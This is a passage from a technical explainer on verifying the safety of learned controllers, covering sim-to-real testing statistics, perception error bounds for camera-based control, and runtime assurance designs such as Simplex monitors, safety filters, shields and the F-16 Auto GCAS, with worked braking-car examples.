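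*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the number of real samples needed than in the robot arm example. It used recorded drives of autonomous cars to estimate quantities such as the closest distance to another vehicle. For this distance at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave an interval as narrow as 807 real samples alone. The variance fell by up to 82.9%. The correlations exceeded 0.9, partly because the simulator had reconstructed the same scenes that the cars recorded. A simulator that generates new scenes may agree less well with reality.

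An engineer can also choose the real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a budget of 100 trials on a real robot and varies factors such as camera position, table height and object position. After each result, it uses a statistical model to choose the next combination. This can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate average performance, but the trials are no longer random draws, so the simple formulas for confidence don't apply.

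All these savings apply to averages of frequent events. If none of the 138 drives contains a crash, the real data can't show how well simulated crashes predict real ones, so the simulator can't correct an estimate of the crash rate in this way.

### How far testing alone can go

Serious accidents are so rare that testing for them directly takes enormous distances. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If an autonomous car has the same rate $r$ and its crashes are independent, the chance of driving $D$ miles without one is $e^{-rD}$. To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

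$$D \geq \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx 300\ \text{million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover the required distance, with no fatal crashes. One fatal crash would raise that distance to about 474 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even longer. If their true rate is 20% lower, the fleet would have to drive more than 5 billion miles to show the difference at the same confidence, which would take about 250 years. The roads, weather and traffic would have to stay representative throughout.

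The calculation also assumes that the cars don't change. A software update creates a new policy, and miles driven under the old policy count as evidence about the new one only if an engineer can justify reusing them. Importance weighting can justify this for small changes to a policy that chooses its actions at random, but not when the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

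## Guarantees for controllers that rely on learned perception

The braking proofs so far assume that the controller knows the distance to the wall. A car that relies on a camera has to estimate this distance from images, usually with a neural network. Each control cycle then has four parts:

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat s_t = p(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

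The camera $g$ turns the state $s_t$ and the surroundings $e_t$, such as light and weather, into an image $o_t$. The perception network $p$ estimates the state from the image, the controller $\pi$ computes an action, and the plant's equations $f$ give the next state. Engineers can usually write down $f$ and $\pi$, and $p$ is a known but huge formula. But nobody has an equation for $g$ that covers every shadow, puddle and dirty lens.

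Without such an equation, engineers can't state precisely what correct perception means. The requirement "if the wall is 14 m away, the network outputs about 14 m" applies to every image that shows a wall at 14 m. A colour image of 360 × 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and no formula picks out the combinations that show such a wall. Verifiers can prove that a network tolerates small changes to the pixels of a given image. But *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that these proofs don't cover other changes, such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

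### What a distance error costs the braking car

Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to the wall is never off by more than 0.5 m. At 10 m/s, the car needs up to 13.5 m to stop. The estimate may be 0.5 m too long, so the controller has to start braking when the estimate falls to 14 m. If the estimate is 0.5 m too short at that moment, the car is 14.5 m away and stops at least 1 m before the wall.

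Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build such a margin into a barrier function. If the car's speed $v$ is known exactly, $\hat h$ is the estimated room left after a full stop, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance error, a deceleration $u$ is acceptable if

$$-v + \frac{v u}{a} \geq -\kappa\,(\hat h - \varepsilon).$$

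Here $a$ is the car's full braking strength, and $\kappa$ determines how quickly the car may use up its remaining room. The controller acts as if the wall were $\varepsilon$ closer than the camera indicates. If the speed estimate can also be wrong, the general condition adds a margin that grows with the size of the action, because the action's effect is then uncertain too.

The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ is correct and that the measurement determines the state. A single image of a wall doesn't show the car's speed, so the car also needs a speedometer. When no action satisfies the condition, engineers often let the controller violate it at a penalty, but then the theorem doesn't apply.

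A fixed error limit is also unrealistic for many cameras, because the error grows with distance. Suppose the network infers distance from the apparent width of an obstacle, which is $2000/d$ pixels at $d$ metres, and can misjudge this width by up to one pixel. At 13.5 m the obstacle is 148 pixels wide, so the estimate is at most 9 cm too long. But a car travelling at 30 m/s with the same brakes needs 115.5 m to stop, and at that distance the obstacle is only 17.3 pixels wide. An error of one pixel can make it seem 122.6 m away, so the controller has to start braking when the estimated distance is 122.6 m.

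An engineer who had measured the error only at short range might add a margin of 0.5 m and have the car brake at a reading of 116 m. The obstacle could then be as close as 109.6 m, in which case the car would hit it at almost 7 m/s. The estimates improve as the car gets closer, but by then it is already braking as hard as it can.

### Staying close to the training data

An error limit may hold only near the states in which engineers collected images. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, use this fact to design the controller. They assume that the plant is linear with known equations, and that the perception error grows by at most $S$ for every unit of distance from a training state. If $R_0$ is the largest error at the training states and $D$ the system's largest distance from them, the error $E$ satisfies

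$$E \leq R_0 + S D.$$

Perception errors in turn push the system away from the training states. Let $D_0$ be its largest distance from them with perfect perception, and let $\phi$ measure how strongly the closed loop reacts to errors. Then

$$D \leq D_0 + \phi E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \leq \frac{R_0 + S D_0}{1 - S\phi} \quad\text{if } S\phi < 1.$$

The published formula has $D_0$ in place of $S D_0$, but the two inequalities give the version above.

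For example, let $R_0 = 0.1$ m, $D_0 = 0.5$ m, $\phi = 2$ and $S = 0.2$, so that each metre from the training data adds at most 20 cm of error. The error stays below 0.34 m, and the system stays within 1.17 m of the training states. With $\phi = 5$, the inequalities give no limit, because a perception error could move the system to a place where the error is larger, which could move it further still. The design method therefore keeps $\phi$ small, although the controller may then follow its planned path less closely.

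The slope limit $S$ has to hold everywhere the system may go, here up to 1.17 m from the training states. Dean and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slope in additional samples plus a margin, which depends on another smoothness constant that they have to assume. Their basic theorem also assumes that the state alone determines the image, so the same position has to look the same at noon and at dusk unless the network's estimate is insensitive to the difference. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) takes a related approach, with an error bound that holds only inside a bounded region and a design that has to keep the system there.

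The 2019 work tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, using images from a dashboard camera. One perception method compared each image with about 200 reference images, and another used a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. In 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the car near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed and the car could no longer follow its path.

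### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues replaced the unknown camera equation with a neural network that generates images. They studied a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A perception network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway's direction, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

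The generator was trained on 10,000 flight simulator images from a 200 m stretch of runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The generator's output goes straight into the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing verifiers can handle it.

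The verification divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all images that the generator could produce for them. The aircraft's equations then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error of less than 10°, would be near the centre after 16 seconds. It couldn't rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway first if it started at some positions near the edge, pointing outwards.

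This proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. Small distances are encouraging, but they don't extend the proof to the real images, because a perception network can respond differently to two similar images. In the first results, the generator also produced faulty images when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, from −1 to 1. The researchers then restricted these numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which reduced the set of images the proof covers.

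The images were also much simpler than a camera's. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images were 200 × 360 pixels, and the verified network received greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply the idea to emergency braking. They call their generator a world model, although it only produces images. It replaces the extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can say which range of conditions a proof covers. The table shows the results for a simulated car that starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, with the starting states divided into 10,000 cells. A similarity of 1 would mean that the generated images matched new camera images perfectly.

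| Image generator and verification method | Similarity to new images | Cells proved safe | Cells shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale generator, 2024 method | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale generator, 2026 method | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator, 2026 method | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The large number of unsafe cells is weak evidence about the camera, because the modelled car can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states even at full braking (7.93 m/s²). The complete result in the second row is also less useful than it looks, because it applies to the generator whose images least resemble the camera's.

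More accurate perception can also make verification harder. A small convolutional network misjudged distance by 0.38 m on average, and the verifier proved 120 cells safe in about 10 GPU-hours. A larger network had an average error of 0.17 m, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe in the same time. Neither average justifies assuming that the error never exceeds 0.5 m. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

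### Modelling the camera's geometry

Engineers can sometimes write down part of the camera equation. For example, the formula $2000/d$ for the obstacle's width follows from perspective, which also determines where the edges of a runway appear in an image taken from a given position.

*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses perspective geometry to verify a neural network that lands an aircraft by camera. It puts the geometric model in front of the controller network so that existing network verifiers can check properties of the landing. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also derives images from states through geometric transformations. Its method bounds the images that an uncertain state can produce and uses those bounds to over-approximate the reachable set.

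A geometric model needs no training images, and an engineer can check its assumptions with physical measurements. But it covers only what the geometry describes, so a model of the runway's edges doesn't include snow that hides them or a truck parked between them.

### Tables of perception errors

Another approach models only the network's mistakes, without modelling the images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental taxiing system. They divided positions into five classes and headings into three, and counted how TaxiNet classified 11,108 images. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 4,748 of those, so the model uses a 67.5% probability of a correct answer in this case.

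These probabilities, combined with simple models of the aircraft and controller, form a *Markov chain*, a system in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A standard program then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35°. This took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, regardless of TaxiNet's size. When the researchers included the table's statistical uncertainty, they could analyse only four steps within two hours. They also ignored errors that were absent from the data. An error that never appears in 2,101 images may still occur in up to 0.14% of cases, with 95% confidence.

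The Markov chain also draws a new error at each step, independently of the last one. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of producing a wrong estimate, and an aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive images all produce wrong estimates is 0.1%. If one long shadow affects all three images, the chance can be close to 10%.

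### Contracts based on what the controller needs

A *perception contract* assigns to each true state a set of acceptable estimates, large enough to contain what the network actually outputs and small enough that the controller stays safe with any of them. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, starts braking when its distance reading falls to 14 m, and then keeps braking. The contract only has to require that the reading is at most 14 m when the wall is 13.5 m away. Readings that are too short make the car stop early but don't endanger it.

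*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) constructs such sets by first learning the centre of each set from data, then choosing its shape and size so that the controller is provably safe. Whether the network's real estimates fall inside the sets still has to be tested empirically. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) focuses on landing.

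Engineers who build the perception network can use a contract to see which errors matter. But if the network breaks the contract in 1% of images, they can calculate the probability of an accident from a Markov chain but not from the proof.

Conformal prediction can put a statistical bound on the perception error, which a reachability tool then treats as a disturbance. If the error grows with range, a single bound for all distances is larger than necessary at short range. In the pixel example, the bound would have to be 7.1 m to cover the error at 115.5 m, so the car at 10 m/s would have to start braking at a reading of 20.6 m instead of 13.6 m.

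*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes separate limits on perception error for different parts of the state space. On a benchmark in which a weak car has to gather momentum to climb a hill, this gave much smaller reachable sets than time-dependent limits did. Later that year, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) used an optimiser to choose the regions. But each region needs its own data, so limits with at most a 1% chance of being exceeded in each of ten regions require at least 990 recorded errors, instead of 99 for a single region.

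### The controller determines which images the camera takes

Error rates measured on recorded images can be wrong in operation even if the weather and the road stay the same. The controller's actions determine where the system goes, and therefore which images the camera takes. The table shows how often TaxiNet recognised the aircraft's position correctly. The last column covers images that passed a check for likely errors, explained below.

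| True position | Images | Correct, all images | Correct, images that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 30% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 44% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 91% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 63% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 42% |

TaxiNet did best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. Its overall accuracy of 62% applies only to this mix of positions. A controller that lets the aircraft drift produces more images from the edges, where the network is less reliable. When the aircraft was on the far left, TaxiNet placed it on the centre line in 38% of images, an error that can prevent the needed correction. The standard controllers in the CARLA tests failed in a similar way.

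Separate error rates for each position solve part of this problem, because the Markov chain calculates how often the aircraft visits each position. But the images from one position can also change with the controller. For example, if a new controller brakes harder, the car's nose dips and the camera points further down than it did in the recordings, so the image can differ even at the same distance and speed. Dean and colleagues note that any statistical guarantee has to account for such a shift when engineers use data from one controller to design another. Engineers can also record new images with the new controller and repeat the analysis, though changing the controller again may shift the images again.

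### Weather, lighting and unfamiliar objects

Lighting alone can greatly change error rates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A data set with equal numbers of both would give 72.6%, which overstates its accuracy at every step of a trip in the dark.

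Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate error table for each condition and derive rules that bound the probability of failure for any sequence of these conditions. An expert has to list the conditions in advance, and someone has to collect images for each, so the bound doesn't cover a condition, such as fog, that the expert left out.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate how well an existing model fits a new environment. They replace each probability in the model with an interval and prove, for instance, that every system within the intervals is safe in at least 98% of runs. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the system there lies within the intervals. If this is 90%, the chance of a safe run there is at least 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%. Wider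 intervals make a fit more likely but weaken the safety bound. The 90% also depends on the engineer's prior beliefs, and the method can't assess an environment without data from it.

An *out-of-distribution detector* is meant to recognise unfamiliar images during operation. It scores how unusual each image looks and rejects those that score above a threshold. Conformal prediction can set this threshold so that the detector rejects a new image of a familiar kind with probability at most 5%. No similar calculation can limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses, because that depends on images nobody has collected. If a detector rejects all 299 images in a random sample of fog images, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that it rejects at least 99% of images of that kind of fog, but can't conclude anything about images of smoke or a fallen tree.

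A network can also err on familiar images. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check to TaxiNet for internal patterns that tend to accompany large errors. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, which raised the accuracy for headings from 70% to 76%. By these figures, it removed about a third of the wrongly classified headings, along with 840 correct ones. Some of the 840 may have had position errors, which the check also looks for. Accuracy fell slightly for positions on the right.

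When the check rejects an image, the modelled system takes another and aborts after repeated failures. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that each image fails independently with a probability of 17.9%, which makes the probability of ten failures in a row about 3 in 100 million. In fog, however, the ten images would probably look much alike, so if the check rejected the first, it would probably reject the rest.

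## Monitors and fallback controllers at run time

TaxiNet's check can flag an image that the network has probably misread, but the aircraft still needs a safe way to respond. *Runtime assurance* combines a monitor with a trusted fallback controller. When the system gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control from the learned policy to the fallback. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that autonomous systems often use this design because AI-based controllers for complex systems are hard to verify. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so engineers can replace the policy without redoing the proof.

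The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a plant is running. If the new software malfunctions, the old software takes over.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A computer can run a fast, unverified sorting routine, check its output, and use a slow, verified routine if the output is wrong. There may be no way to tell whether a control command is correct, but the monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the command. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747 and is much simpler than the normal one. The normal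 controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

Sha also says engineers have to verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the fallback, and that the fallback will run on time and work correctly despite all the faults it is meant to handle. A fallback on the same computer as the policy is useless if the policy can crash that computer.

### The switching rule for a braking car

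Suppose a learned policy drives a car towards a wall at $v = 10$ m/s and can accelerate at up to $A = 2$ m/s². The monitor checks the car every $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, and the fallback brakes at $b = 4$ m/s² or more, without delay. If the monitor leaves the policy in control, it can't intervene for another 0.1 s. In that time the car travels at most 1.01 m and reaches at most 10.2 m/s. It then needs $10.2^2/8 \approx 13.0$ m to stop. The policy may therefore stay in control only if the distance $d$ to the wall satisfies

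$$d \ \geq\ v\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b} \ \approx\ 14.0\ \text{m}.$$

Below 14.0 m, the fallback takes over. If the car can stop in time at the start, this rule keeps it safe whatever the policy does. A check leaves the policy in control only if the car will still be able to stop in time at the next check, so the fallback always starts braking while it can still succeed. The threshold depends heavily on the interval between checks, and would be 29 m with one check per second.

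A monitor that checks each command before the car executes it can wait longer before switching to the fallback. If the policy commands constant speed, the car travels 1 m before the next check and then needs 12.5 m to stop, so the monitor can accept the command down to a distance of 13.5 m. Phan (2019) calls a command *unrecoverable* if, within one time step, it leads to a state from which the fallback is not guaranteed to preserve safety.

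The proof no longer depends on the policy, but it still depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road limits braking to 3.5 m/s², a car that passes a check 14.0 m from a wall and accelerates until the next check will then need 14.9 m to stop but have only 13.0 m. It will hit the wall at 3.6 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, try to reduce this weakness by adding an uncertainty monitor, which can trigger the switch to the fallback before the system reaches the usual threshold. They report that the design handles a class of physical failures as well as software failures.

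### Finding the recoverable states

A short formula describes the states from which the car can stop, but most systems are more complicated. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use barrier functions to find these states in advance. The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the steps:

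1. Predict the state that the policy's next command would lead to.
2. Simulate the fallback from that state for a fixed time.
3. Accept the command if the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in a set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback.

The simulation can include new obstacles as they appear, but its predictions become less accurate further ahead. It also checks safety only at discrete time steps, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the time between steps.

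*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't require engineers to verify the fallback in advance. The fallback can be another neural network that suggests escape routes. The system checks each suggestion at run time, and if the latest one fails, it follows the last one that passed. The check still relies on a model of the physical system, so it might approve an escape route that is unsafe because a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

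### Safety filters and shields

A Simplex monitor switches abruptly between two controllers. If it returns control to the policy as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out motors and makes for an unpleasant ride. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. A safety filter based on a barrier function avoids the switch by changing the policy's command as little as necessary. At each moment it solves

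$$\min_{u \in U}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $u$ is the command actually sent and $U$ contains the commands that the machine can carry out. For many systems $\dot h$ changes linearly with $u$, and a computer can solve the problem very quickly. The Robotarium, the testbed where Akella and colleagues measured their robots' errors, uses a filter of this kind.

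For the car, $h$ is again the room left after a full stop, $d - v^2/(2b)$. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, the constraint becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$u \leq b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table gives this limit at 10 m/s. The motor can't exceed 2 m/s², and negative values mean braking.

| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration allowed, $\kappa = 1$ per second | Highest acceleration allowed, $\kappa = 10$ per second |
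|---|---|---|
| 27.5 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 17.5 m | −2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 14.0 m | −3.4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 13.5 m | −3.6 m/s² | 0 |
| 12.5 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A small $\kappa$ makes the filter intervene early and gently, while a large one makes it behave almost like a switch. The theorem assumes that the filter updates its command continuously. With $\kappa = 10$ and an update every 0.1 s, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 14.0 m will, at the next update, be 1.5 cm short of the room it needs. Engineers therefore have to add a margin for the update interval.

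The filter can also allow for disturbances by requiring the constraint to hold for every disturbance in a given set. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking the set's corners is enough if the disturbances enter the equations linearly and the set has flat sides.

A *shield* does the same job for a model with finitely many states and actions. Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells toward a wall and can change its speed by at most one cell per move before each move. With two free cells ahead and a speed of 3, it can't avoid the wall. Even if it slows to 2, it uses up both cells, and slowing to 1 on the next move still takes it into the wall. An algorithm finds all such states by marking every state in which each action leads to a crash or to an already marked state, repeating until it finds no more. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. With five free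 cells and a speed of 3, it would block the robot from keeping its speed but let it slow down.

When a shield's model represents a physical robot, each cell covers many positions and each speed value covers a range of speeds. The model must include every state that an action might lead to from any of those positions and speeds, or the shield may allow a move that ends in a crash.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

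Switching rules, filters and shields check the policy's commands, but not whether the plant responds as the model predicts. ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors for both the commands and the plant's response from a safety proof in KeYmaera X. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applies ModelPlex to a small robot that drives towards an obstacle.

In their model, the robot can stop instantly and must choose a new speed at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may drive at any speed up to $V$ if the distance to the obstacle is at least $\varepsilon V$. Otherwise it must stop. ModelPlex turns the model and its proof into two conditions that a computer can check with simple arithmetic:

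- The *controller monitor* checks the next command. The new speed $v$ must be zero, or it must lie between 0 and $V$ while the distance is at least $\varepsilon V$.
- The *plant monitor* checks the next measurement. If $t$ seconds have passed since the command, $t$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ and the new distance at least $v(\varepsilon - t)$.

The controller monitor checks commands before the robot carries them out. When it rejects one, the program issues a stop instead, and the safety proof still applies.

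The plant monitor checks only what the safety proof needs, because ordinary sensor noise would constantly set it off if the motion had to match the model exactly. Suppose the robot's top speed is 25 cm/s, $\varepsilon = 0.22$ s, and the measured distance to an obstacle falls from 50 cm to 10 cm within 0.2 s. The robot can have covered at most 5 cm of this, so the obstacle must be approaching at about 1.75 m/s, although the model assumes it is stationary. The plant monitor raises no alarm, because the proof requires a distance of only 0.5 cm at that moment. The controller monitor allows another step at full speed, and the obstacle hits the robot 0.05 s later. The plant monitor detects the mismatch at the next measurement, after the collision.

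VeriPhy extends the proof from this model to the machine code that runs on the robot. It combines the monitors, the fallback and the calls to the untrusted controller in one program. It then replaces real numbers with intervals of 32-bit integers, with a proof that any condition that holds for the intervals also holds for the real numbers inside them. If the intervals are too wide to determine whether a condition holds, the program treats the condition as violated. A compiler with its own correctness proof then translates the program into machine code. A policy network with a backdoor like those of Szász and colleagues could still produce a dangerous command, but the verified program would check that command like any other.

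The proof assumes that the software connecting the program to the sensors and motors works correctly, that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the program's memory, and that the sensor readings are exact. The test robot's laser sensor could be off by 3 cm, so Bohrer and colleagues left a safety margin of about 3 cm. The sensor detected about 94% of obstacles, and the margin doesn't cover the ones it missed completely.

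In the tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at between 10 and 25 cm/s. One controller was deliberately faulty and accelerated to maximum speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The monitors didn't raise excessive false alarms. These results show that the verified program was fast and accurate enough for a slow robot with strong brakes, which is an easy case for a model that assumes instant stopping.

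### What the guarantee covers after an alarm

As long as the plant monitor raises no alarm and the other assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the robot is safe. After an alarm, the theorem guarantees only that the robot was safe up to the last measurement that passed the check. Bohrer and colleagues state that the fallback's safety can't be guaranteed once the physical assumptions fail. Their program then stops its control loop and hands over to unverified recovery software.

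The fallback therefore needs some margin beyond the proved threshold. Suppose the car passes a check at 14.0 m, but its motor is stronger than the model assumes and accelerates the car at 3 m/s² instead of 2. At the next check the speed is 10.3 m/s, which is more than the model allows, so a plant monitor that compares speeds raises an alarm. By then the car is 13.0 m from the wall and needs almost 13.3 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if the fallback brakes at once. An extra margin of 30 cm would have prevented the collision. To choose this margin, an engineer has to know how far the plant can depart from the model in a single step, which can't be determined from the model itself.

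If the brakes are too weak, detection helps even less. On the wet road, the monitor can detect the problem 0.1 s after the fallback starts to brake, because the speed has fallen by 0.35 m/s instead of at least 0.4 m/s. But the car is already braking as hard as it can, and it would have needed about 1.9 m more room when it began to brake.

The safety limit can also change suddenly, for instance when a pedestrian steps onto the road between the car and the wall. *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) notes that engineers usually handle such changes by redesigning the controller during operation, which is often too slow, and proposes a faster emergency response. However, if the pedestrian is 10 m away and the car needs 12.5 m to stop, braking cannot stop the car in time under any switching rule.

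### Training a policy with a monitor

Monitors can protect a physical system while a policy is still learning. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch cites 2018 work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that uses ModelPlex monitors this way. If the monitor blocks unsafe actions, the policy can explore the others without crashing the system.

This protection depends on the model too. A monitor built for braking at 4 m/s² lets the learner try full acceleration 14.0 m from the wall, even on a wet road where the car can no longer stop in time. Once a plant monitor detects a mismatch with the model, the proof gives no reason to prefer the actions it allowed over those it blocked. The learner could keep exploring, but without a safety guarantee.

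Frequent interventions are undesirable too, so Mitsch proposes using the monitor as part of the reward. For the car at 10 m/s, the safety margin could be its distance from the wall minus 14.0 m. A policy that receives this margin as feedback can learn to keep its distance before it reaches the limit. After training, a neural network verifier checks whether the policy satisfies the monitor's condition for all inputs. Where it doesn't, the monitor stays in place to block unsafe actions. Mitsch describes how existing tools could work together this way but reports no experiment with the whole system.

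Comparing safety margins in simulation with those on the physical system might also reveal a sim-to-real gap. If a car kept at least 3 m of margin in simulation but often has only 1 m on the road, something must differ between the two, even if the monitor has never had to intervene. Mitsch lists this comparison as an open challenge.

### Automatic recovery of fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), installed on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014, applies runtime assurance to human pilots. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the two intersect, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g.

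Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This recovery is stronger evidence than a simulated one, because the sensors, the terrain map and the prediction of the aircraft's motion all had to work together in a real emergency. But a single success doesn't show how often the system fails. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a reliability of 98%, without saying what it measures.

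The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can also switch it off, interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical for the system's acceptance, but it also means that an aircraft can fly into the ground while Auto GCAS is working as specified.

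### Shared sensors

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the policy can make the same mistakes. Suppose the car's camera places the wall 0.5 m too far away. With the wall apparently 14.0 m away, the policy passes a check and accelerates until the next one, when the fallback controller takes over. The car hits the wall at about 2 m/s. If the camera doesn't detect the wall, the monitor approves full acceleration.

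Giving the monitor its own radar would help if the radar and the camera rarely fail together. The monitor could then use the shorter of the two distances, but it would also brake whenever either sensor reported an obstacle that wasn't there.

Auto GCAS tests its hardware and software for failures, because a recovery based on false information can be worse than none. If the navigation system wrongly reported which way was up, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull towards the ground. When the tests find a failure in a supporting subsystem, Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery, so the pilot doesn't have its protection until that subsystem works again.

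### When stopping isn't safe

A car facing a wall can stop and stay there. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback might instead be to fly a circle known to be free of obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a spacecraft, which can enter an orbit that stays clear of another spacecraft without using fuel. The aeroplane uses fuel as it circles, so the circle is safe only for a limited time, and a complete proof has to include what happens afterwards.

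Even a car can't always stop safely where it is. On a motorway, the car behind may hit it. A fallback controller could pull over to the hard shoulder instead, but it would have to steer, find the lane markings and detect other traffic. Engineers would then have to verify perception software similar to the part of the policy they didn't trust.

Limits can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. A design with a separate monitor for each limit is easier to verify and extend, but it may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary while doing so. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop.

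### False alarms

Every margin that protects against a model error also causes unnecessary interventions. The monitor designed for braking at 4 m/s² takes over at 14.0 m even if the car's real brakes could stop it in 10 m.

Even rare errors add up when a monitor runs continuously. At ten checks per second, a false alarm rate of one in a million per check produces about one unnecessary stop every 28 hours. False alarms may lead people to turn the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably be enough to make pilots do this.

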